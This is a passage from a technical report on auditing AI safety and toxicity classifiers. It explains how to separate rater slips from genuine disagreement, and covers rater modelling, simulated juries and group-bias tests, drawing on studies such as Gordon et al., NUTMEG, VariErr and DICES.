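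HaloGuard's review shows how hard such claims can be to assess from outside. Its developers attributed 731 of 1,420 apparent failures to wrong labels. They may be right, but they were judging their own product, and a failure they reclassified no longer counted against it. They also attributed many apparent failures to disagreement over "frequently ambiguous prompts", although they put only 41 of the 1,420 in the controversial group.

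A developer that excuses a model's apparent error by saying the label is wrong should show that careful raters agree with each other and disagree with the label. If it says instead that the item is contested, it should show that careful raters still split when they apply the same policy. One employee's opinion that a case "could go either way" is not enough to establish either claim.

The raters shouldn't know what the classifier decided. Reviewers for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) relabelled 84 disputed responses without seeing the automated verdict or the original label. They confirmed 58 of the automated evaluator's 74 misses and overturned the other 16, so a developer who had blamed all 74 on noisy labels would have been wrong about most of them.

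A fair review also has to include items scored as correct, because reviewing only the failures can lower the error count but never raise it. If the classifier learned from people who made the same mistakes as the test's labellers, some of the answers scored as correct will be wrong in the same way as the labels. Ideally, the auditor uses only the raters' votes to decide which items are contested, does so before running any classifier, and applies the same list to every classifier. If a doubtful item turns up later, it should be removed from every classifier's score.

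The developer should also be able to say what the raters disagree about, such as a phrase in the policy with two reasonable readings or a missing fact about the speaker. The auditor can then check whether the explanation fits the item. For example, vague policy wording about insults doesn't excuse a classifier for missing a bomb threat in the same post.

When raters are truly split on an item, a classifier isn't wrong to choose either side, but its verdicts should still be consistent. Some of the models in Hu's benchmark changed many of their verdicts when the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" were swapped. That is a model failure regardless of how the raters voted.

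## How can a rater's slip be told from a settled opinion?

A "safe" vote on a threatening post looks the same in the data whether the rater skimmed past the threat or read it closely and took it for a joke. An auditor who wants to discount the careless vote and keep the considered one needs more evidence, which can come from other raters, a second answer by the same rater, or the rater's reasons.

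### Comparing each rater with the others

The classic method, developed for medical records, comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). It estimates each rater's error rate when nobody knows the true labels. The model assumes that each item has one hidden true label and that each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true label. With two labels, the table shows how often the rater calls safe items unsafe and how often they call unsafe items safe.

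The expectation-maximisation algorithm estimates the true labels and the confusion matrices together. It usually starts from the majority labels and works out how often each rater departs from them. It then re-estimates the true labels, giving more weight to raters with low error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. This can be more accurate than a majority vote because two reliable raters can outweigh three careless ones.

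The algorithm can mistake a careful rater's minority view for error. Suppose five raters label 100 posts and all agree that 40 are safe and 40 are unsafe. The other 20 posts quote a slur in order to criticise it. Three raters call all 20 safe, and two call them all unsafe. Starting from the majority labels, the algorithm counts 60 posts as truly safe and gives the two dissenters a false alarm rate of 33%, though neither has made a slip. The other three raters match the majority label on every post, so the next pass makes "safe" certain for all 20 posts, and the estimates settle there. The dissenters' "unsafe" votes then count for less on every other post, including those that contain open threats.

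In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) measured this effect in simulations, where they knew every rater's real opinion. They divided 150 raters into groups of about 80% and 20% and gave each of 500 items five labels. As the groups differed on more items, Dawid-Skene and four other methods kept recovering the larger group's labels but got more of the smaller group's labels wrong.

NUTMEG, a model by Ivey and colleagues, infers a separate true label for each group and treats only departures from a rater's own group as noise. It recovered most of the smaller group's labels, but it needs a lot of data on small groups. When a group made up 30% of the raters, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on that group's opinions. A group that made up 10% would have needed more than 15. On real ratings of offensiveness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels did not do significantly better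 than the alternatives, and Ivey and colleagues suspect that the groups didn't differ systematically in those ratings. NUTMEG also can't distinguish a rater who sincerely disagrees with their own group from a careless one. There are probably many such dissenters, since no single trait determined how people rated toxicity in the survey by Kumar and colleagues.

### Asking the same rater twice

It is fairer to compare a rater's answer with their own earlier answer than with other raters' answers. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out that people can be consistent with themselves even on questions where they aren't expected to agree with each other.

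Gordon and colleagues built their correction, the disagreement deconvolution, on this idea. They define a rater's primary label as the one the rater would give most often if they labelled the same item many times, paying attention each time and not remembering earlier answers. Any other answer is a flip, and the flip rate p is the probability that a given answer is a flip.

Nobody can observe p directly, but an auditor can observe how often raters contradict themselves. On a question with two possible answers, a rater's two answers match if both are the primary label, with probability (1 − p)², or if both are flips, with probability p². The rate of self-contradiction, r, is therefore

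r = 1 − (1 − p)² − p² = 2p − 2p²

and solving for p gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If raters contradict themselves on 18% of repeated items, then p = (1 − √0.64)/2 = 0.10.

The next step is to correct the vote on each item. If a share s of raters have "unsafe" as their primary label, the observed share of "unsafe" votes is q = s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p, which rearranges to

s = (q − p) / (1 − 2p)

With a flip rate of 0.10, an observed "unsafe" share of 30% becomes (0.30 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20) = 25%. The correction lowers the minority's share because the majority has more people who can slip. Suppose 25 of 100 raters think the item is unsafe and 75 think it is safe. On average, 2.5 of the 25 flip to "safe" and 7.5 of the 75 flip to "unsafe", which produces 30 "unsafe" votes.

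Gordon and colleagues then draw at least ten labels per item from the corrected shares and score the classifier against each one separately.

Raters often contradict themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowd workers label 50 posts as offensive or not, then label them again two weeks later. The workers repeated only 74.4% of their labels, which implies that a label differed from the rater's settled opinion about 15% of the time. Two different raters agreed 68.3% of the time. Even if all raters had held identical opinions, slips at that rate would have made two raters disagree on 25.6% of posts, so differences of opinion add only about six points to the disagreement rate. The sample is small, however, and the posts were chosen for high disagreement in the original data. Dropping a few bad raters wouldn't have helped much, because across this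 and three other tasks even the most consistent person repeated only 81.5% of their labels, compared with 67.5% for the least consistent.

Flips can explain more of a lopsided split than of an even one. At a flip rate of 15%, correcting for flips shrinks a 20% minority to 7%, but a 40% minority only to 36%. Flips at this rate could therefore explain most four-to-one splits, but they would explain little of the 60-to-40 splits on the contested items in the running example.

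The time between the two answers matters too. Abercrombie and colleagues found that most of the earlier studies they reviewed repeated items within a single session, so raters may have remembered their first answers. Two studies that varied the gap found that raters contradicted themselves more often after longer gaps. A short gap therefore makes raters look too consistent, while a very long one may pick up real changes of mind.

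Raters who contradict themselves haven't always made a slip. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a fact checker who labels an article differently the second time because a different part of it caught their attention. That person might accept either label, but the deconvolution gives a classifier credit for only one. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to separate ambiguous items, on which raters contradict themselves, from subjective ones, on which raters disagree with each other but stay consistent. In their test, two researchers who sorted the items by hand barely agreed on which were which (a kappa of 0.26 for the offensive-language posts), and the categories they settled on didn't predict how well raters agreed with each other or with their own earlier labels.

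A rater can also make the same mistake twice. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who believes that sarcasm is offensive but regularly fails to notice it. Shown "Whatever you say, boss" twice, this rater answers "not offensive" both times. The matching labels would look like a settled opinion, but the rater would reject them if someone pointed out the sarcasm.

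### Estimating flips from the data at hand

Few datasets have enough repeated labels to calculate a flip rate for each rater and item. Gordon and colleagues therefore pool items with similar levels of disagreement. Their largest dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, has 1.8 million online comments and 100,696 repeated labels, which they divided into 20 strata. Where between 55% and 60% of raters said "toxic", raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so the flip rate was about 0.176. A comment with six "toxic" votes out of ten then has a corrected split of about 65 to 35. (The worked example in the paper gives 54% and 28% because it sets aside another 18% as non-primary labels, but the ratio is nearly the same.)

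Using one pooled flip rate for a whole stratum can remove a small minority of raters who hold a firm view. Suppose 10% of raters are sure that a post is unsafe and no rater mislabels it by accident. If the stratum's flip rate is also 10%, the correction subtracts 0.10 from 0.10 and puts the minority's share at zero. When the observed share is below the flip rate, the formula gives a negative number, which Gordon and colleagues replace with zero.

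When a dataset has no repeated labels, matrix factorisation can be used to estimate how often raters slip, or "flip" a label. This technique, common in recommender systems, predicts each person's label from patterns shared by similar raters, and any label it predicts wrongly counts as a flip. But a rater with a firm, unusual opinion is also hard to predict, so the method can count that opinion as a flip. On a dataset of web pages rated for adult content, it put the flip rate at 22.6%, while repeated labels put it at 5.4%. Most of that difference is probably settled opinion that the factorisation couldn't predict.

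Both estimates feed into a formula that assumes a rater is as likely to flip from "unsafe" to "safe" by mistake as the reverse. This is doubtful in safety work because someone who skims is more likely to miss a threat than to imagine one. Suppose 30% of raters consider a post unsafe but miss the problem one time in five, and the other 70% always say "safe". The observed "unsafe" share is 24%. The raters contradict themselves 9.6% of the time, which gives a flip rate of about 5%, and the formula adjusts the share to 21%, which is further from the true 30%.

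There is a little direct evidence that people's label changes follow a pattern. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports on one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into stages three times, weeks or months apart. In two of the myths, the expert moved the start of a stage by exactly one step about twice as often as chance would predict. A study of one person reading myths is weak evidence about safety raters, but it would be surprising if their slips were perfectly random.

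### What the correction changes

The table gives the scores of a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label. It would be perfect on every task if scored against majority labels. Gordon and colleagues instead score it against individual raters, first counting every vote and then removing the estimated flips.

| Task | Metric | Every vote counted | Flips removed, using repeated labels | Flips removed, using matrix factorisation |
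|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | ROC AUC | .697 | .734 | .806 |
| Adult content | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% | 83.5% |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | – | 62.6% |
| Word meanings | Accuracy | 98.7% | – | 99.7% |
| Image recognition | Accuracy | 90.1% | – | 91.1% |

The perfect majority predictor loses much less on the control tasks, word meanings and image recognition, where people mostly agree. On toxic comments it gets the .73 mentioned earlier, and its recall is only .494, so about half of all settled "toxic" opinions are about comments that most raters considered fine.

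Gordon and colleagues describe these figures as the highest that any classifier could reach. Given their estimates, that is right for accuracy, so the accuracy figures estimate the error floor, but it is wrong for ROC AUC, which measures ranking. The majority predictor gives the same "not toxic" verdict to a comment that 40% of raters find toxic and to one that nobody does. A classifier with graded scores could rank the first above the second and so exceed .73. Part of the gap between .73 and the best published model's .95 may therefore come from comparing yes-or-no verdicts with graded scores. Still, when Gordon and colleagues tested a real toxicity model, its ROC AUC fell from .973 against majority labels to .726 against primary labels.

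The credibility result is the least certain in the table. It is based on 50 articles with no repeated labels, and the factorisation classified 30% of the answers as flips. If many of those flips were settled opinions, the true ceiling is closer to 49% than to 63%.

Gordon and colleagues checked their correction on 577 Jigsaw comments that some raters had labelled three or more times. They took each rater's most common answer as the primary label and compared the resulting scores with those from a single answer per rater. The correction closed about a quarter of the gap between the two sets of scores in accuracy and about a third in ROC AUC.

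### Asking raters to explain and recheck

Repeated labels show that a rater changed their answer but not why. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) also collected reasons in *VariErr NLI*, a study of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four trained raters labelled 500 pairs of statements on which earlier raters had disagreed, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, each rater saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error only if everyone who gave it rejects their own explanation.

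In one pair, the text said that a price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents," and the question was whether the item can cost as much as $5. One rater had labeled this a contradiction because "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." On review, that rater rejected the explanation, since the lowest possible price doesn't determine the highest. Two of the other three raters still accepted it, so a majority vote among them would have kept a label that the original rater no longer supported.

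By this test, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors, or about 15%. Removing the rejected answers raised agreement between raters from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so much of the disagreement was not error. Using peers' judgments instead would have raised agreement to 0.69 and left only 642 labels. But some of that extra agreement comes from deleting labels that the raters who gave them stood by.

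Chew and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that the two ways of defining an error gave opposite results on ambiguous items. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high on these items as on others, but the odds that raters later rejected their own label were about a third lower. An auditor who scored against the consensus would therefore find many errors on items where raters were less likely to reject their own labels. The ninefold figure is partly a result of the method, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels.

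Chew and colleagues also propose a test of whether a task has one shared truth. If it does, disagreement should depend mainly on the item. If raters have different standards, some should be consistently stricter than others, and certain pairs should keep accepting each other's reasons. In this dataset, raters differed in strictness about as much as items differed in difficulty, and some pairs did align. They take this as evidence for individual standards, but caution that two raters may also agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training. The dataset has only four raters, which makes it hard to draw further conclusions.

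Rechecking can misclassify both slips and settled opinions. Raters who see three colleagues' explanations may abandon a sincere minority view because they feel outnumbered, and the method would then count that view as an error. A stubborn rater may defend a real slip. Raters can also reject a clumsy explanation while still believing the label. An auditor could reduce the social pressure by having raters review their own answers before they see anyone else's.

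The procedure took roughly 20 minutes of work per item across the four raters, each of whom spent about 26 hours on the labels and 15 on the review. *EVADE* (2025) explores whether language models could write and check the explanations instead. This would save raters time, but a model can only judge whether a reason is plausible, not whether a particular person still believes it. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that raters who used the same type of reasoning were highly likely to choose the same label. This suggests that explanations in a safety audit could show which reading of the policy each rater had in mind, although Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested their procedure only on language inference.

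### Finding label errors automatically

The easiest check is to look for rare labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked all 878 labels by how few of the four raters had given them, and 42 of the top 100 were errors. Raters stood by the other 58, so deleting the 100 rarest labels would have removed more opinions than slips. GPT-4, which was also given the explanations, found 46 errors in its top 100, about as many as a ranking by peers' judgments (47), though newer models might do better. Detectors that only tracked how easily a small model learned each label found 18 to 24 errors in their top 100, compared with about 15 for random guessing.

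Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) is a widely used method that needs only one label per item. It starts with a model's predicted probabilities for items that the model didn't see in training. The threshold for each label is the average probability that the model gives that label on the items that carry it. If posts labelled safe have an average "safe" probability of 0.9, the method flags a post labelled unsafe when the model gives "safe" a probability of at least 0.9. Using a separate threshold for each label compensates for models that are more confident about one label than another.

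The method assumes that each item has one true label and that the chance of a mistake depends only on that label. Neither assumption suits contested content, where some posts are much harder to label than others. If raters split evenly on a post, a well-calibrated model should give each label a probability of about 0.5, and the method usually won't flag the post. The problem arises when the split is lopsided. Suppose 92% of raters would call a post safe, but its only label came from one of the other 8%. The model gives "safe" a probability of 0.92, and the method flags the label as an error whether the rater slipped or meant it.

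Even on images, a flagged label isn't necessarily a slip. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in the ImageNet dataset were wrongly labelled "projectile". The labellers were right, because a missile is a projectile and the categories overlapped. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged in a standard set of small images didn't match the ones that people recognised.

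If an audit takes its probabilities from the classifier being audited, or from another model trained on the same labels, the method will flag items on which the classifier confidently contradicts the reference label. Some of those labels will be wrong, but others will be correct and mark the classifier's worst mistakes. Deleting the correct ones would raise the classifier's score without improving the classifier.

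## What does modelling each rater show?

A rater's labels can follow a consistent rule, such as marking every quoted slur unsafe. A rater model learns such patterns from one person's labels and predicts how that person would label items they haven't seen. With a model of each rater, an auditor can estimate which raters would reject a classifier's verdict and look for what those raters have in common.

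### One output per rater

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) gave a single language model a separate output for each rater. The outputs share an encoder, which turns a post into a list of numbers, and each has its own small layer that uses those numbers to predict one rater's label. Training on a post adjusts the shared encoder and the outputs for only those raters who labelled it. The trained model can then predict every rater's label for a new post, and the majority of those predictions can serve as a single verdict.

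Davani and colleagues tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen raters had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three labels per post. Against the majority labels, the model reached an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels. Eighteen separate models, one per rater, scored only 53.5, presumably because some raters had labelled too few posts to train a model.

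Predicting each rater's label first gives a better prediction of the majority label. Davani and colleagues point out that two posts with the same insult can get opposite majority labels just because different raters labelled them. A classifier trained only on majority labels has to learn from that contradiction, even if every rater was consistent.

The method needs a lot of labels from each person. On Reddit comments that 82 raters had labelled for six emotions, it beat the ordinary classifier on only two emotions. Twenty-nine of the raters had fewer than 1,000 labels each, and some had no positive example of an emotion to learn from. Without those 29, the method did better on four emotions, though by less than the usual variation between runs. Safety datasets can have far fewer labels per rater. In the toxicity survey by Kumar and colleagues, most raters labelled about 20 comments. As a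 compromise, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters raters who tend to agree and models each cluster. It reports better results than with either majority labels or a model per rater, but it still puts a rater who agrees with nobody in a cluster with other raters.

The predictions can also be badly wrong about individual posts. Every rater who saw the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" labelled it hateful, but only 44% of the model's outputs did. If a classifier failed to flag this post, an auditor who trusted the predicted split would wrongly excuse the clear error as a case where raters disagree.

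### Simulated juries

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user decide whose predicted labels count. The user fills twelve jury seats, either with particular raters or by trait, such as six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description and predicts each juror's rating of a comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). It averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages. In the study, a median of 1 or more counted as toxic.

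The jury model predicts a rating by combining the text with the rater's identity and traits, much as a film recommender combines a film with a viewer's history. It learned from the comments that Kumar and colleagues collected. On new comments, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. A version that knew raters' traits but not their identities was off by 0.81, and a standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for everyone, was off by 0.90. The standard classifier was also much worse for some groups than others, with an error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. The jury model's errors for these groups were 0.65 and 0.62, respectively.

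Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to compose juries, and could use 16 of them. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members found in the original data. On average, they changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. The changed decisions were mostly about divisive comments. Two random raters disagreed on these comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

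The make-up of the juries probably doesn't explain all of that 14%, because the jury system is also more accurate than the standard classifier. Its error in predicting the average rating of real ten-person panels was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. So a jury with the same make-up as the original raters would probably have changed some decisions too. To isolate the effect of jury make-up, an auditor should compare two juries within the same system.

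The system can also search for a counterfactual jury, which is the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict. If p is the number of seats each group has now and p* the number after the change, it minimises

Σ (p − p*)²

over all groups, while keeping twelve seats and requiring the opposite verdict. Suppose the predicted ratings of a comment average 0.8 in one group and 1.3 in another. With six seats each, the jury's average is 1.05, so the comment counts as toxic. Giving one more seat to the first group lowers the average to 1.01, and a second brings it to 0.97, which reverses the verdict. This comment's label depends heavily on who is asked. If no possible jury would support a classifier's verdict, on the other hand, the verdict is probably a model failure, provided that the predicted ratings are right.

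Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could use juries to avoid taking a position on policy and to deflect blame for its decisions. The platform still chooses the jury, so it remains responsible for the result.

### Learning each rater's rules

A simulated jury shows how raters would vote but not what in the text they are reacting to. Oesterling and colleagues designed Annotator Policy Models to show this. Each is a small, readable model of a single rater's implicit rules, learned from labels alone, so raters don't have to explain their decisions.

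The researchers first used GPT-4o to list the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and chatbot responses. They removed near-duplicates, grouped the rest and had GPT-4o name each group, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts. A second model then marked each concept as present or absent in each text. A typical text contained about ten. The concepts are meant to be factual, such as whether a text mentions a weapon, and each rater's model learns whether that rater considers the mention harmful. Because every rater's model uses the same marks, any difference between two models should come from how the raters judge the content.

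Oesterling and colleagues tried two kinds of model. The first, non-negative logistic regression, gives each concept a weight and calculates

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ))

where each c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and no weight w can be below zero. The starting value b comes out negative, so a text with no risky concepts gets the label "safe". In the model of GPT-4o's own labelling, "weaponry" had a weight of 1.33 and "substances" 1.19. If b were −2, a text with weaponry alone would have a 34% chance of being unsafe, and a text with both would have a 63% chance.

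The second kind is a list of rules, and a text is unsafe if any of them applies. Each rule is one concept or several joined by AND. GPT-4o's list included "weaponry", "explosives and explosive devices", and "substances AND drug consumption methods".

Both kinds treat a text as safe until some concept counts against it. This prevents absurd rules, such as treating a text as safe because it mentions food, but it means that no concept can make a text safer. Suppose a rater objects to slurs except when someone quotes them to criticise them. The model can represent that exception only if the list has a concept like "slur used as an insult". If the list has only "slur", the model will misrepresent the rater on the very posts that raters disagree about.

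### How well the rules match the raters

Oesterling and colleagues first tested their method on five language models acting as raters. The paper's summary gives an accuracy above 80%, but the detailed results range from 71% to 83% on BeaverTails and from 74% to 80% on a second dataset, WildGuardMix. The rule lists also missed many "unsafe" labels, so a list can leave out much of what leads a rater to label a response unsafe. The list for Qwen3-4B, for example, caught only 47% of the BeaverTails responses that this model had labelled unsafe.

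In another test, the researchers checked whether the method could detect a difference they had introduced between raters. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. As expected, the model of the first copy relied on drug concepts and the model of the second on weapon concepts. This is encouraging, but weapons and drugs closely match entries in the concept list, and a difference over tone or intent would be harder to detect.

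They also edited texts to remove the concepts behind an "unsafe" prediction, then had the rater label the new version. The rater's new label usually matched the prediction. However, one edit turned advice on mailing a bomb into advice on mailing a gift. Nearly any rater would change their label after that, so the match doesn't show that the model had captured an individual rater's policy. In other cases, the editing model only added a note that the text was fictional.

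### What the rules showed about human raters

For the DICES-350 conversations, Oesterling and colleagues made a new concept list that separates the user's behaviour from the chatbot's, with entries such as "model: asks a follow-up question". They learned a rule list for each human rater and another for the expert labels, then looked for rules in each rater's list that were missing from the expert list.

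Some raters called a conversation unsafe when the user was being harmful, even if the chatbot had responded safely. The task was to judge the chatbot's response, so these raters had misread the instructions. Some of them may have been careless, because the analysis appears to cover all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had dropped for poor work.

Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues treat both objections as signs that the policy didn't make clear whether deflection was good enough. That is plausible, but some of these raters might want a chatbot to object even if the policy clearly allowed deflection. The researchers acknowledge that the method shows what raters disagree about, not why. Still, an auditor who knows that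 deflection is the issue can ask these raters about it directly.

To compare groups of raters, the researchers learned a list of rules from each group's majority labels. The millennials' list included a rule against answering false claims kindly and then changing the subject, which the older raters' list did not. This rule applied to a conversation in which a user argues that the Earth is flat and the chatbot eventually asks, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" A rule on the college-educated raters' list applied to a chatbot recommending tea for a cough.

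The paper scores how well such rules explain group differences. Among the conversations that group A calls unsafe and group B calls safe, the score is the share to which a rule unique to A applies and no shared rule does. If 24 of 40 such conversations meet this condition, the score is 0.6. A high score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two groups formed at random would also disagree on some conversations, and with only 350 conversations to fit, the method could probably find unique rules for them too.

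### Does a rater's background predict their labels?

A multilevel model can separate a rater's general strictness from the effects of the conversation and the rater's background. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted such models to DICES ratings from 252 people on 1,340 conversations. In simplified form, rater i's underlying score for conversation j is

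score = α + uᵢ + vⱼ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + noise

where α is a baseline, uᵢ is how strict the rater is, vⱼ is how unsafe the conversation tends to seem, and the x terms are traits such as race or age. Two cut-offs turn the score into "safe", "unsure" or "unsafe". The model assumes that raters' strictness values come from a common distribution, so it pulls its estimate for a rater with few labels toward the average. It is also Bayesian, which means that it combines the data with prior assumptions and produces a range of plausible values for each effect.

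Differences between individual raters and between conversations accounted for about 59% of the variation in the scores. Adding the raters' backgrounds and the phase of data collection to the model raised this only to 60%. Most of the variation linked to background had therefore already been counted as differences between individual raters.

Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations of traits seemed to matter. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a conversation as unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Other estimates are very uncertain. According to the paper, Indigenous raters with at most a high school education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe, but the 95% range is 0.79 to 15.71, and the study had only ten Indigenous raters across all education levels. The paper contradicts itself about whether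 older or younger raters were stricter.

Even when groups of raters really differ, knowing a person's group may tell us little about how that person rates. Assuming that a group difference holds for each member is the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) added layers to a model with one output per rater, with each layer shared by raters of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. On toxicity ratings from 5,002 people in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, these layers did not significantly improve performance, and layers for randomly formed groups worked about as well. For women's ratings, the F1 was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with them and 62.4 with random groups.

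*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a larger language model, Llama 3 8B, and 147,297 labels from five datasets, including DICES-350. When the model had already seen a rater's labels on other texts, adding the rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little, and adding an ID number improved them much more. For raters it had never seen, the traits barely helped. The gains from traits came mainly from raters whose combination of traits was unique, so the model was using the traits to identify individual raters.

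The same thing may explain part of the jury model's success with traits alone. It used more traits, including politics and religion, and its training data included other ratings by the people whose ratings it predicted.

This is a problem for replacing missing raters with simulated ones. A simulated "Black woman" may just be a stereotype, and the stereotype can even get the direction wrong, for example by making her stricter than outsiders about content that targets Black people. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, though they rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did.

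### Testing whether a classifier sides with one group

Either verdict on a single contested item may be defensible. But if a classifier keeps agreeing with the same raters across many contested items, it disagrees with the other raters systematically, and that pattern can't be justified by the items being ambiguous.

Classifier A departs from the majority on 45 of the 100 contested items. Suppose that on 60 of the 100 the same two groups of raters oppose each other, one with 60% of the raters and the other with 40%. If A's departures were spread evenly across the 100 items, it would side with the smaller group on about 27 of the 60. If all 45 fell among the 60, it would side with the smaller group 75% of the time. A classifier that tossed a coin on each item would side with the smaller group that often less than once in 10,000 tries. Four in ten raters support each of the 45 verdicts, but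 the ambiguity of the items can't explain why A sides with the same group so often.

Classifier B differs from the majority label on only 10 items, so it matches the larger group on at least 50 of the 60 items. It therefore leans even more heavily than A, despite its lower error rate against majority labels. A company may want either lean, but it then has to defend that choice on its merits.

Real groups divide less neatly, so the test needs a comparison with chance. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, had GPT-4 rate the DICES-350 conversations and correlated its ratings with those of ten groups defined by race and gender. They then shuffled the group labels among the 112 raters 5,000 times to find the correlations expected by chance. All the real correlations fell within the chance ranges. This doesn't show that GPT-4 matches every group equally well, because the ranges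 were wide and the dataset was too small to detect differences that might matter. Agreement with GPT-4 also varied about as much within groups as across all raters.

A classifier may be more lenient or stricter than raters for reasons unrelated to demographics. GPT-4 called 27 conversations safe that most raters called unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a subject such as medicine or law. GPT-4 was stricter than most raters on another 21 conversations, and in 15 of those the chatbot had made a biased statement or failed to challenge one. Lowering the threshold for calling a conversation unsafe would bring GPT-4 closer to the raters on advice but further from them on bias, whereas it could fix a classifier that was too lenient on every topic. An auditor should therefore count misses and false alarms separately for each topic.

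Repeating the test on other data also helps. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) calculates what share of each demographic group is among the quarter of raters closest to a model. When it profiled the models on the dataset the raters had labelled, the closest groups differed between models. When it used profiles from three other datasets, the models consistently aligned least with men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

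The groups can come from demographics or from clusters of raters who vote alike. The auditor should choose the groups before seeing the classifier's verdicts, and form any clusters from items outside the test. If the classifier leans towards one group's labels, an Annotator Policy Model of the classifier may suggest why, since Oesterling and colleagues have modelled language models this way. If the classifier and that group appear to share a rule against follow-up questions, for example, the auditor can write pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the chatbot asks one, run the classifier on them, and have real people from both groups label them.

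## How should raters be asked, and how many are needed?

Most safety datasets record one label per rater per item. A rater who finds a post clearly unsafe may give it the same label as one who could have gone either way, and later analysis can't fully distinguish the two. An auditor who collects new labels can change the question and choose how many people to ask.

### One label or every reasonable label

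In a forced choice, a rater picks exactly one label. A response set instead contains every label the rater considers reasonable, so the rater can answer a safe-or-unsafe question with "safe", "unsafe" or both. An American who knows that "Cheesehead" is both a football nickname and a wartime slur could mark both, but in a forced choice would have to guess which meaning applies.

Response sets can help explain a 60-to-40 split. If the policy wording is ambiguous or context is missing, many raters should mark both labels. If raters hold different values, most should mark one label and reject the other. This test is imperfect because a rater who has never heard of a slur in the sentence will mark only one label, however ambiguous the sentence is, and some raters will probably mark both labels to avoid deciding.

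In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues think response sets may be easier for raters than forced choices when there are two options, because raters don't have to break ties. With many options, response sets could take longer, because raters have to consider each option separately.

### From what raters think to what they pick

Guerdan and colleagues study "judges", which are language models that rate other models' outputs. A prompted safety classifier is one example. They describe the votes on an item as

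O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the distribution of considered response sets, the share of raters who would settle on each set after careful thought. E gives the probability that a rater's error turns one set into another. F gives the probability that a rater with a given set picks each label when allowed only one. O is the resulting split of votes, which is all a forced-choice dataset contains.

With two labels, most of F is already known, since a rater who accepts only "unsafe" will pick "unsafe". The unknown part is f, the chance that a rater who accepts both labels picks "unsafe". If nobody slips,

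share of "unsafe" votes = u + f · b

where u is the share of raters who accept only "unsafe" and b is the share who accept both. Suppose that f is one half, and compare two posts:

| | Accept only "unsafe" | Accept only "safe" | Accept both | Forced-choice vote for "unsafe" | Find "unsafe" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First post | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Second post | 30% | 10% | 60% | 60% | 90% |

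An auditor couldn't tell the two posts apart even with a million forced-choice votes on each. Knowing f wouldn't help, because it is the same for both. When 60% of raters vote "unsafe", anywhere from 60% to 100% of raters could find that label reasonable.

Asking the same raters again can be misleading here. If the raters who accept both labels pick at random each time, raters overall will contradict themselves on 30% of repeated readings of the second post, even if no one makes a mistake. The correction by Gordon and colleagues would treat these contradictions as flips and remove them.

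In the model, E and F vary by item but not by rater. Real raters probably break ties differently, and a cautious one might choose "unsafe" every time. An auditor who measures f on one panel therefore can't assume it will hold for another.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without rater error, θ can be recovered from O only if the task is "fully specified", meaning it has one option for each possible response set. A yes-or-no question therefore needs a third option that raters are told to choose whenever both answers are reasonable. An ordinary "unsure" option isn't enough, because raters also choose it for other reasons.

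### The cutoff

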